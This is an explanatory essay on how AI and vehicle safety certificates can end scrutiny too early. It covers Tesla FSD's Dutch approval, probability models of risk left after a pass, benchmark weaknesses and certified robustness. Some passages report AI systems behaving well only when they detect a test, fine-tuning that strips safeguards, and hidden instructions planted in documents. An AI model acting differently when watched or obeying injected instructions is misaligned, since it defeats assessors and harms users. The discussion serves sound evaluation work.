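# Safety certificates as stopping rules: what happens to scrutiny of AI systems after they pass

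## What a safety certificate says and how it can end scrutiny

A safety certificate is a statement by an assessor that a named product or organisation met stated criteria at a stated time. Makers of cars and medical devices have long needed official certificates before they could sell their products, and developers of AI systems now collect them too, along with auditors' opinions and scores on public tests. Buyers, officials and users who might otherwise have kept looking for faults can treat a certificate as a reason to stop. Often they are right to, because a large part of a certificate's purpose is to spare them that work.

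On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised, software that takes over much of the driving while a person watches the road. RDW had spent more than 18 months on the approval. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Tesla could then offer the software to Dutch owners, and within weeks other countries began to rely on RDW's approval. By mid-June nearly 40,000 cars had covered some 24 million kilometres since the approval, with no incident that RDW considered relevant.

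Lithuania's transport safety administration was next to adopt the Dutch certification, without running its own test programme, as The Next Web reported in *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving software just landed in its second European country*. Estonia followed on 29 May, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels. Finland took the same Dutch approval but spent months asking questions about it.

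### The form of a certificate

The terms for this work overlap in everyday use. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which people score and compare AI systems. An audit examines a system or an organisation against set criteria and ends in a report or an opinion. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, borrows a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria that existed before the assessment. Accreditation is a higher body's confirmation that a laboratory or an auditor is competent to issue certificates, although in health care an accredited hospital has itself passed an inspection. Assurance covers all the work of producing and communicating evidence that a system is trustworthy.

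It is convenient to give "certificate" a wide sense that takes in certifications, audit opinions and official clearances, because they all share one form:

*Issuer A states that object X met criteria C, under conditions S, at time T.*

The Dutch approval fits it like this.

| Part | In the Dutch approval |
|---|---|
| A, the issuer | RDW |
| X, the object | FSD Supervised, version 2026.3.6, on Teslas with the latest generation of hardware |
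| C, the criteria | More than 400 regulatory requirements, with exemptions where the system departs from existing rules |
| S, the conditions | Use in the Netherlands, by a driver who stays attentive, can take over at once and remains responsible |
| T, the time | 10 April 2026, with provisional validity of at least 36 months |

The version number, the count of requirements and the period of validity come from The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). The hardware limit and the exemptions come from Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency. Traficom also explains that to get an exemption for new technology that does not fit the current rules, the applicant must demonstrate a level of safety at least equivalent to what those rules require, which is a modest standard. RDW's own wording varied slightly. It called the system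 "safer than other driver assistance systems" in its explanation of the new approval, but used the phrase "at least as safe as" in June.

X, C, S and T together define a certificate's scope, and a change in any of them takes the user outside it. RDW warns that the American version of FSD Supervised is not comparable with the European one, so a driver in Texas cannot rely on the Dutch approval. Likewise, when Reuters reported that independent researchers had found Tesla's American safety statistics misleading, ETSC, a critic of the approval, noted that the finding did not directly apply to the European product.

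The conditions on a test result are the easiest part to lose. The National Physical Laboratory tested NeoFace V4, facial-recognition software from the Japanese firm NEC, for the police forces of London and South Wales. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in performance between demographic groups if the police set the "face-match threshold" to 0.6. The threshold is the degree of likeness, on a scale from zero to one, at which the software reports a match. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the study and also stated the condition, as 0.6 or above. The two forces said the study had given them the confidence to resume using facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments*. If an officer later lowers the threshold below 0.6 to catch more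 faces, the laboratory's finding no longer applies, even though the software is the same.

### Two places where checking stops

A stopping rule specifies when to stop gathering evidence and act on it. Abraham Wald formalised the idea in the 1940s for inspectors who examine goods one item at a time. After each item, the inspector divides the probability of the results so far if the batch is bad by their probability if it is good. The inspector rejects the batch if this likelihood ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise examines another item. If α is the tolerable chance of rejecting a good batch and β is the tolerable chance of accepting a bad one, the upper limit is roughly (1 − β)/α and the lower limit is roughly β/(1 − α). If both chances are set at 5 per cent, the inspector accepts the batch once the results are about 19 times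 likelier to have come from a good batch than from a bad one.

Economists who study search (for a job, say, or a low price) hold that a searcher should keep looking until the expected gain from one more look is worth less than the time and money it would take. For someone looking for faults, the expected gain is the chance that the next check finds a fault, multiplied by the harm that finding it would prevent.

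In both versions, one decision-maker chooses the tolerable errors, pays for the testing and lives with the result. A certificate splits these roles between people. RDW decided when the evidence was good enough for its own purposes, and a regulator who adopts its approval also adopts the way RDW weighed the risk of error against the burden of more testing. A country with icy two-lane highways might have set different limits on error.

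Checking can therefore stop in two places. The first is the assessor's stop, which everybody intends, because an authority has to finish testing before it can approve anything. The second is the downstream stop, when people who did not do the testing cut back their own checks because somebody else has finished. No single person or organization makes this second decision, and the issuer may not want it. RDW, for example, raised the frequency of Tesla's mandatory reports from yearly to monthly after the approval.

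A regulator can keep examining a system after another regulator has approved it, as Finland's Traficom did. It examined how drivers get their hands back on a moving steering wheel, how the cameras handle overtaking on winding, hilly roads, and a setting that let drivers choose a speed up to 50 per cent above the detected limit. Others objected to the speed setting too. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reported that a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against EU-wide approval. Germany made its support conditional on a 10 per cent cap and a new name for the product, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report that put the number of member states with national approvals at ten by early November.

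The pressure led Tesla to request changes, which RDW approved on 3 November, including a cut in the speed margin from 50 to 10 per cent (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). The product was renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. Finland recognised the approval a week later, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026), and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the EU-wide vote. The countries that kept asking questions got a different product from the one that had passed, though this does not prove that Lithuania was wrong to move early. The speed setting was a known feature, and the dispute was over whether to allow it.

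### Who could keep looking, and what they save by stopping

Five parties could keep checking after the assessor finishes: the developer, the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use), the user, the regulator and the courts.

A developer that stops testing saves money and also avoids finding weaknesses that would be awkward to know about. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm which documents its system's weaknesses shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where they are. In a dispute, a known risk that the firm left alone can hurt it more than one it never wrote down.

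A deployer that relies on the certificate doesn't have to run its own trial. Business customers already save work in a similar way with SOC 2, an auditing standard for how a supplier protects its customers' data. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that no statute made SOC 2 compulsory; large buyers began to require it when choosing suppliers. Asking for an auditor's report is much cheaper than inspecting every supplier.

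Users may watch a certified system less closely, and with driver assistance this can weaken the basis for the certificate. Traficom describes the driver's active monitoring as the system's main means of controlling risk. A driver who relaxes because the authorities have approved the car therefore removes one of the conditions for that approval. Such over-reliance is one of ETSC's main concerns. Whether drivers actually behave this way is a question for experiments.

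Relying on a certificate saves regulators track time and expert staff, and sometimes spares them an argument. In June the Dutch MP Habtamu de Hoop asked for a pause in the approval of Tesla's self-driving system, after Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW disputed safety statistics. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused. He had a fair answer to the complaint, since RDW had relied on its own testing and not on the statistics. But he also treated the pass as a reason not to look again when he rejected a suggestion to consult ETSC, saying that this would cast doubt on a system RDW had tested independently.

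A certificate reduces the technical argument a court has to hear, because a judge who accepts it as evidence of reasonable care does not need two sets of experts to dispute the design from the beginning.

### The case for relying on certificates

The economic argument for certificates is that most buyers cannot test an AI system themselves, so they stop scrutinising it once it is certified because they lack the ability, not out of laziness. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are more likely to succeed financially. Only 27 per cent thought they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

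Papakonstantinou and colleagues liken the result to George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose a carefully built system costs 80 to make and is worth 100 to a buyer, while a careless one costs 20 and is worth 40. If half the systems on sale are of each kind and buyers cannot tell them apart, no sensible buyer pays more than the average value, 70. The careful developer loses 10 on every sale at that price and leaves the market. Buyers can then get only careless systems, for 40 or less, although they would have paid 90 for a careful one if they could have recognised it. An honest certificate repairs this market if it adds less than 20 to the cost of each sale and buyers act on it. If every buyer tested the product again anyway, the money spent on the certificate would be wasted.

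Certificates also save repeated work. If each of the EU's 27 member states had matched RDW's 3,000 hours of testing, they would have spent 81,000 hours on one driver-assistance system, and RDW alone issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components. Some of the checks would have been impossible to repeat because manufacturers give RDW commercially sensitive information that it cannot always pass on. An outsider may therefore have to choose between trusting RDW and knowing less than it does. An article in Fortune (2026) extends the argument to insurers, who find it hard to cover catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI because they have no trusted third party's assessment to work from.

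The argument depends on the certificate tracking the quality buyers care about. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who propose a certification scheme of their own, complain that current assessments mostly measure a model's outputs in controlled settings and leave out how the model affects people once it is in use. They also fear that developers will treat the minimum standard as the target. NTIA thinks voluntary certification could help people navigate the AI market if the scheme is rigorous and independent enough. It doubts that anyone could certify every AI system, and records the worry that compulsory certification before release would favour established companies.

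AI systems and their makers can already hold several kinds of certificate in the wide sense. Developers publish benchmark scores and system cards, which describe the developers' own tests of a model. Auditors use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to certify an organisation's procedures for managing AI. The EU's AI Act provides a conformity marking for high-risk systems, and medical regulators clear diagnostic software for sale. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires bias audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) judges that the law was apparently too narrow to change employers' practices much. The newest kind is the outside audit of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. In the version that Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes, developers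 volunteer for checks by licensed private bodies and gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity" in return.

People who receive any of these certificates must choose whether to keep checking after a competent assessor has finished. Lithuania and Finland chose differently in the spring of 2026. When is it a mistake for everyone else to stop when the assessor does?

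## How far a pass should lower one's guard: a worked model

How much checking a person can safely give up after a pass depends on how likely a fault still is. A small probability model can roughly estimate this.

### One test, two faults

Suppose a company wants to buy a customer-service chatbot and worries about two faults. The chatbot might give dangerous advice to a user who pushes it hard enough, or it might leak one customer's data to another. An assessor has tested it for dangerous advice only. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the chatbot has that fault, and let *s* be the probability that the test catches the fault if it is there. A chatbot without the fault always passes.

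Now set *p* at 10 per cent and *s* at 80 per cent, and imagine 1,000 chatbots of this kind. A hundred of them have the fault, and the test catches 80. The other 20 pass along with the 900 sound ones, so 20 of the 920 that pass are faulty, which is about 2.2 per cent. In symbols, the probability of the fault after a pass is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Nobody tested for leaks. If the probability of that fault was also 10 per cent before the test, and the two faults are independent, it is still 10 per cent after the pass. A buyer who mistakenly treats the pass as evidence about everything else will put both faults at 2.2 per cent.

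| Probability of | Before the test | After a pass | What an over-reader believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice (tested) | 10% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Data leak (untested) | 10% | 10% | 2.2% |
| At least one of them | 19% | 12% | 4.3% |

A better test would not help much, because even one that caught every case of dangerous advice would only lower the bottom figure in the middle column from 12 per cent to 10.

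### How far monitoring can slip

The company can also catch faults once the chatbot is in use, by reading samples of its conversations, for example. Let *d* be the probability that this monitoring catches a fault before it does harm, and let *L* be the loss if it doesn't. Expected harm is then

*H* × (1 − *d*) × *L*,

where *H* is the probability of at least one fault. If *d* is 60 per cent before certification, expected harm is 0.19 × 0.4 × *L*, or 7.6 per cent of *L*. After the pass *H* is only 12 per cent, and expected harm climbs back to its old level when *d* has dropped to about 36 per cent. The certificate leaves the company safer as long as

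*d* after > 1 − (1 − *d* before) × (*H* before / *H* after).

That leaves considerable room to cut monitoring, so a company can reasonably reduce it from 60 per cent to 50. But a company that over-reads the pass believes *H* is 4.3 per cent, so it expects less harm than before certification even if it stops monitoring altogether. If it does stop, its true expected harm rises to 12 per cent of *L*, more than 50 per cent higher than before testing.

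The company can relax less after a pass when more is left untested. With four untested faults instead of one, each at 10 per cent, the break-even point rises from 36 per cent to 54, so vigilance can fall by only six points before reaching it.

The model simplifies by using the same loss for either fault and counting it once even if the chatbot has both. If the two faults did separate damage, the break-even point would change only slightly, to about 34 per cent. Unequal losses matter more. If a leak does ten times as much damage as bad advice, the break-even point is 57 per cent.

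The model also assumes that monitoring works equally well on both faults, but a company can change how closely it watches for each. Counting the two kinds of damage separately gives an expected harm of 8 per cent of *L* before certification. If the company stops watching for dangerous advice after the pass and keeps watching for leaks as before, expected harm falls to about 6 per cent. If it instead stops watching for leaks and keeps watching for dangerous advice, expected harm rises to about 11 per cent. The pass is therefore a good reason to move effort away from the fault the assessor tested for.

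### How good the test really is

The 80 per cent was an assumption, and in practice *s* is often a guess. Search planners know this problem well, because they use the same formula after searching a patch of sea without success.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain how they later estimated how much weight to give that silence. They capped the sensors' chance of hearing a working beacon at 90 per cent, because estimates from manufacturers and operators had been too high in earlier searches. They also allowed for the possibility that the crash had destroyed the beacons, which lowered the chance of detection to 77 per cent.

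Even that was far too high. When investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. Both had probably failed, and the wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. The analysts had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map assuming neither worked, and the wreck was in one of that map's high-probability areas. A sonar search found it in April 2011, after a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that planners who treated the searched area as cleared would not have found it.

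A search ship will miss a dead beacon however many times it sweeps the area, and some AI tests may have the same weakness. A model that recognises a test might behave well whenever it is tested. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the chatbot test cannot detect dangerous advice at all, and that otherwise it works as before. A single pass then leaves a 3 per cent chance that the fault is present, not much worse than the earlier 2.2 per cent. Three passes would bring that chance under 0.1 per cent if each miss were independent. But if the test may be blind to the fault, repeating it can never bring the chance below 1.1 per cent, so the assessor eventually needs a different test.

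The rule for passing also affects *s*. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared two rules for approving an update to an AI model. The lenient rule blocks the update only if the data show significant harm. The strict rule approves it only if the data show that the new version is no worse than the old, within a set tolerance. In one simulation, the harm from the update slightly exceeded the tolerance in one of 32 areas of performance. With 512 test examples per area, the lenient rule approved the update in 99.7 per cent of trials and the strict rule in 2.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose a violation small enough to be hard for any test to detect. Even so, a pass under the lenient rule in that setting would lower a 10 per cent risk only to 9.97 per cent.

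Strictness has a price, because sound systems begin to fail. When the team tried a strict rule on small networks that read handwritten digits, it rejected every proposed update, including some that raised average accuracy, because there were only about 36 test examples per digit. If *g* is the probability that a sound system passes, the full formula is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*],

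and a pass is good news only when *g* is larger than 1 − *s*.

### Faults that go together

The over-reader's mistake was to treat a test for dangerous advice as a test for leaks. It would be less of a mistake if the two faults tended to occur in the same chatbots, perhaps because careless developers produce both. Let *c* be the probability that a chatbot that leaks data also gives dangerous advice. After a pass, the probability of a leak is its old value multiplied by

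(1 − *sc*) / (1 − *sp*).

If *c* is 10 per cent, the faults are independent and the chance of a leak stays at 10 per cent after a pass. If *c* is 50 per cent, the chance falls to 6.5 per cent. If the faults always occur together, it falls to 2.2 per cent and the over-reader is right. If no chatbot has both faults, a pass makes a leak slightly more likely, raising the chance to 10.9 per cent.

All three patterns turn up in real tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 language models. Results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so a good result on one is strong evidence about the other. Strictness in refusing had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01). Models that did well on those two benchmarks tended to do badly on a test of over-refusal,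 or refusing harmless requests, with correlations of around −0.7. A company that buys a chatbot because it did well on a refusal test should probably watch more closely for harmless customer requests that the chatbot refuses.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which pattern applies. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) scored 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. In a subset examined more closely, benchmarks that shared a scoring method agreed more than benchmarks that shared a subject. Some of the agreement between safety tests may therefore come from the scoring method.

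For AI agents, which use software tools as well as producing text, the links look weaker still. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.22 between agent benchmarks across 18 models. One pair looked strongly opposed in a sample of seven models (−0.64) but turned out to be unrelated across all 18 (0.02), so any small comparison is weak evidence. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that the benchmarks disagree because refusing a user's harmful request and ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page or an email require different abilities.

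These correlations can't be used directly as *c* in the formula because they compare models' scores, not the presence of faults. But they suggest that over-reading a pass is fairly harmless between near-duplicate tests and hard to justify elsewhere.

### What an update does to the result

So far the chatbot has stayed the same after its test. Suppose instead that each update has a probability *u* of changing it so much that the old result no longer applies, and that the risk then returns to *p*. If *h* is the risk just after the pass, the risk after *n* updates is

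*p* − (*p* − *h*)(1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *u* at 10 per cent, the risk of dangerous advice rises from 2.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent after five updates and 7.3 per cent after ten. This increase is one reason to give certificates expiry dates, although the risk in the formula depends on the number of updates rather than the time elapsed.

The buyer may not be able to count the updates. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) looked at nine AI developers that sell access to their models over the internet. None of them published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering customers was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Changing a safety filter or a model's standing instructions can also make the system differ from the one the assessor tested, even if the model itself stays the same.

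An update may well make the system safer, but a buyer can't assume that it will. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, 227 of 719 matched set-ups showed a compromise with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but not with Opus 4.8, while seven showed one only with Opus 4.8. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, by 22.8 percentage points for Grok.

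Rerunning the old test on a new version provides less reassurance than it seems to. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports fresh searches for attacks on successive generations of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time against Gemma 2, 34 per cent against Gemma 3 and 12 per cent against Gemma 4. With three runs per model, these figures show little more than the direction of change. The more useful finding for an assessor is that harmful attacks found on one generation worked on another only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the time. An assessor who tries last year's attacks on this year's model will miss most of its weaknesses, so *s* drops even though the test is identical.

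Testing every update does not fully solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues note that if each version is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before, the small declines can add up to a model far worse than the one that originally passed. Comparing every new version with a fixed reference would prevent this.

### Testing again until it passes

A developer whose chatbot fails can repair it and resubmit it, as testing is meant to encourage, or resubmit it unchanged and hope it passes. If each attempt catches the fault 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a faulty chatbot has a 20 per cent chance of passing on a single try, a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three tries and a 67 per cent chance in five. To allow for up to *k* tries, *s*<sup>*k*</sup> replaces *s* in the original formula. With five tries, the risk after a pass is 7 per cent. The buyer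 sees the same certificate however many tries it took, and the risk is higher only because the failures are hidden. Sound chatbots always pass in this model, so a single recorded failure would reveal the fault.

Abraham Wald's inspector also keeps testing as the results come in, but sets the limits for passing and failing before starting. The problem is extending a test because its result was unwelcome. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on assisted and automated driving, gives the example of a manufacturer that extends a road test after missing its target. The extra distance gives a car that is worse than the requirement another chance to pass by luck.

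Trying many versions and keeping whichever one passes has the same effect. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues put 100 harmful candidates through a test that wrongly passes any one of them at most 5 per cent of the time. At least one passed in 97.5 per cent of trials. When they tightened the test in proportion to the number of candidates, that share fell to 3 per cent.

Selective reporting happens in AI, at least with rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, under a policy that let some developers publish only the score they preferred. To measure the effect of luck alone, the team entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Several of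 the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and the Arena measures popularity, not safety. But luck inflates published results in the same way on any noisy test whose failures stay private.

### Who applies for the certificate

The last assumption is that the chatbots that come forward for testing are typical. Where certification is compulsory, as it is for cars, careful and careless makers all have to apply. Where it is voluntary, the makers of faulty systems may be keener to have it. If they are *r* times as likely to apply as everybody else, certified systems will be worse than uncertified ones whenever

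*r*(1 − *s*) > 1.

With *s* at 80 per cent, careless makers would need to be more than five times as keen as careful ones. With a weak test, a much smaller difference would be enough.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found a case of this. TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman checked popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to sites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail, and installed their downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (5.4 per cent), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without one (2.5 per cent). The gap remained after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and also among sites complex enough to offer downloads or sign-up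 forms.

By these counts, an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to carry the seal. If TRUSTe's checks caught half of the bad applicants, bad sites must have been about four and a half times as likely as good ones to apply. Edelman gives reasons to think the checks caught fewer than half. TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' descriptions of themselves, had reportedly revoked two seals in ten years, and had not required a change from any member after 3,416 complaints.

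TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman first circulated them. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal, and that every site that earned one had to change something first. Both sides could be right. If all the rejected applicants were untrustworthy, then about a sixth of all applicants were, and the checks removed most of them but still left a higher share of untrustworthy sites among those certified than among ordinary websites.

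A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe had no rule against bundling spyware or sending hundreds of emails a week, so a site could honestly meet TRUSTe's criteria and fail SiteAdvisor's. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. If so, the study measures what happened to people who read too much into the seal, and they would have done better to prefer sites without one.

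None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 sites listed in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. Edelman's explanation is that users learn slowly, so bad sites can benefit for years from a reputation that good sites built.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, about 1 per cent, were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones was not statistically significant. The extra checks also slowed approval. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals when Edelman looked, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

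## How narrow AI test results come to be read as general safety

Few people would take a test for dangerous advice as evidence about data leaks if they saw the two faults side by side. They usually make the mistake later, after several people have passed the result along. The assessor stated that a particular system met particular criteria under particular conditions at a particular time, but the customer hears that the product passed.

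People can read any of the four parts too broadly. They mistake one property for all the others (C), test conditions for real use (S), the tested version for the current one (T), or an organisation's procedures for its products (X). People can read too much into even a mathematical proof, as with certificates for image classifiers.

### A guarantee that the answer stays the same

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "stop sign", to a picture. A change too small for a person to notice can switch the label, and researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example. Early defences each blocked particular attacks, and attackers looked for others. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle of attack and defence in which the attacker needs only one undefended route.

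Certified robustness is an attempt to end the cycle of attacks and defenses with a proof. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states that if a picture is certified, the classifier's answer stays constant for every change within a specified set. The usual set contains all changes smaller than a radius *r*, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. No attacker can switch a certified picture's label with a change smaller than *r*, whatever method they use.

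Randomized smoothing is a popular way to get such a guarantee because it works with almost any classifier. It has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and count the labels. The most frequent label is the answer.
3. From the counts, work out *p*₁, a value that the winner's true frequency almost certainly exceeds, and *p*₂, a value that the runner-up's almost certainly stays below.

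The radius is then

*r* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. It turns 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.1 into −1.28.

The formula works because moving the picture also moves its cloud of noisy copies, and after a small move the old and new clouds still largely overlap. A move of size δ can lower the winner's converted frequency by at most δ/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount, so the two cannot meet until δ reaches *r*. If σ is 0.5 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a winner with at least 90 per cent of the votes and a runner-up with at most 10 per cent give a radius of 0.64.

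The guarantee is already narrower than the word "certified" suggests. It applies only to the voting procedure, so a company that runs the classifier once per picture to save money doesn't have it. Each certificate also covers only one picture. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the number of runs at thousands to tens of thousands per picture, and says that a small share of the certificates, typically kept below 0.1 per cent, may be false. The paper, which promotes a rival method with exact guarantees, argues that even this error rate is too high where security is critical.

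### Why a stable answer is not a secure one

Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics. They object that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest picture with a different label, when the classifier's owner doesn't know whether the current label is right. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a stop sign so that the classifier labels it a speed limit. If most of the noisy copies also get that label, the procedure certifies the wrong answer. The radius then measures how much the picture would have to change before the classifier might label it correctly.

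They give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same label for every picture, with 75 per cent of the votes. The classifier is useless, but with σ at 0.5, each picture still gets a certified radius of about 0.34.

The guarantee also depends on how one measures a change. A typical research photograph, 224 pixels square with three colours, contains 150,528 values. An attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by only 0.17 per cent of the brightness range before exceeding the radius of 0.64. Brightening the whole picture by 1 per cent of the range moves it a distance of about 3.9, six times the certified radius. The label would very probably stay the same, but the certificate does not guarantee it. Cullen and colleagues prove the general version of this mismatch, and note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting a picture.

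The guarantee also does not cover attacks such as planting a hidden trigger in the classifier during training or stealing the model by querying it. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the certificates to models that read both pictures and text, but only for the picture in a prompt, not the words. A customer who hears that a chatbot has certified robustness could easily assume that it resists manipulation through typed text, which is the simplest way to attack it.

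Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can even help attackers, who can use the certificate's radius to rule out places to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, which is awkward for certificates meant to reassure the public.

Their larger worry is that a deployer who trusts the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences. They offer no data on deployers' behaviour to support this prediction, and they concede that partial protection is still an improvement. If small changes to pictures really threaten a product, a certificate against them lowers the risk, and the deployer loses that benefit only by cutting back on defences against threats the certificate never covered.

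### From benchmark scores to real use

A benchmark score is much weaker evidence than a proof, yet people read more into it. The score is the share of a fixed set of tasks on which a model's output satisfied a scoring rule. Anyone who treats it as a measure of harmlessness must assume that the tasks resemble what users will ask, that the scoring rule identifies harm, and that the developer did not train the model on the tasks or close copies of them.

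Benchmark designers often leave these assumptions unexamined. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used a team of 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The team found recurring weaknesses in how designers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16 per cent came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The disagreements that Desai and colleagues found among safety benchmarks suggest that the problem persisted after the review.

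*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, the problem that gives the paper its title. The models in the study are now long out of date. These benchmarks still have some value, since a more capable model may well give fewer wrong answers about medicines, but their scores add little to what a buyer could already infer from the model's general ability.

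Even if a benchmark measures the right thing and its 400 prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, a model that gives no harmful answers to them could still have a failure rate of up to 0.75 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A rate that high would produce 7,500 harmful answers in a million requests.

Real use also involves conversations longer than one message. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that a system can look safe when testers send it single messages and still fail over a long conversation. This is partly because a longer conversation gives the system more chances to fail. If a model fails on 0.5 per cent of messages, and each failure is independent, about 9.5 per cent of 20-message conversations will contain at least one failure. Attackers can raise that rate by spreading a harmful goal over several innocent-looking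 messages and using each refusal as a hint about what to try next.

Kasneci and Kasneci conclude that safety is a property of the whole deployment, including the software around the model, the people who use it and the organisation that is supposed to catch its mistakes. Their perspective article does not measure how common failures of this kind are, but it explains why adding more prompts to a benchmark would not close the gap between test results and safety in use. A benchmark of isolated prompts does not test what happens when a busy employee approves whatever the model suggests.

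### The system that changes after the test

In the earlier model of updates, the old test result could stop applying each time the developer released a new version. Deployers can change a system too. They may fine-tune the AI model, which means training it further on their own examples, often to teach it a company's products or tone.

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* also reports that ordinary, harmless training data weakened the safeguards, though to a lesser extent. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and developers have had years to respond, but somebody still has to test a model again after fine-tuning to know whether the result behind its certificate applies.

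Adding tools to a model can change the risk even when the model stays the same. If an assessor tests a chatbot that can only write text, the worst outcome of a misunderstanding is a bad answer. Once the company connects the same chatbot to its email and customer records, a misunderstanding can delete a file or send someone's details to a stranger. The chatbot will also read text from outsiders, which can contain hidden instructions. Kasneci and Kasneci note that giving a model documents to consult may make its answers more accurate but also expose it to such instructions. A buyer who sees only the better accuracy score will think the system has become safer.

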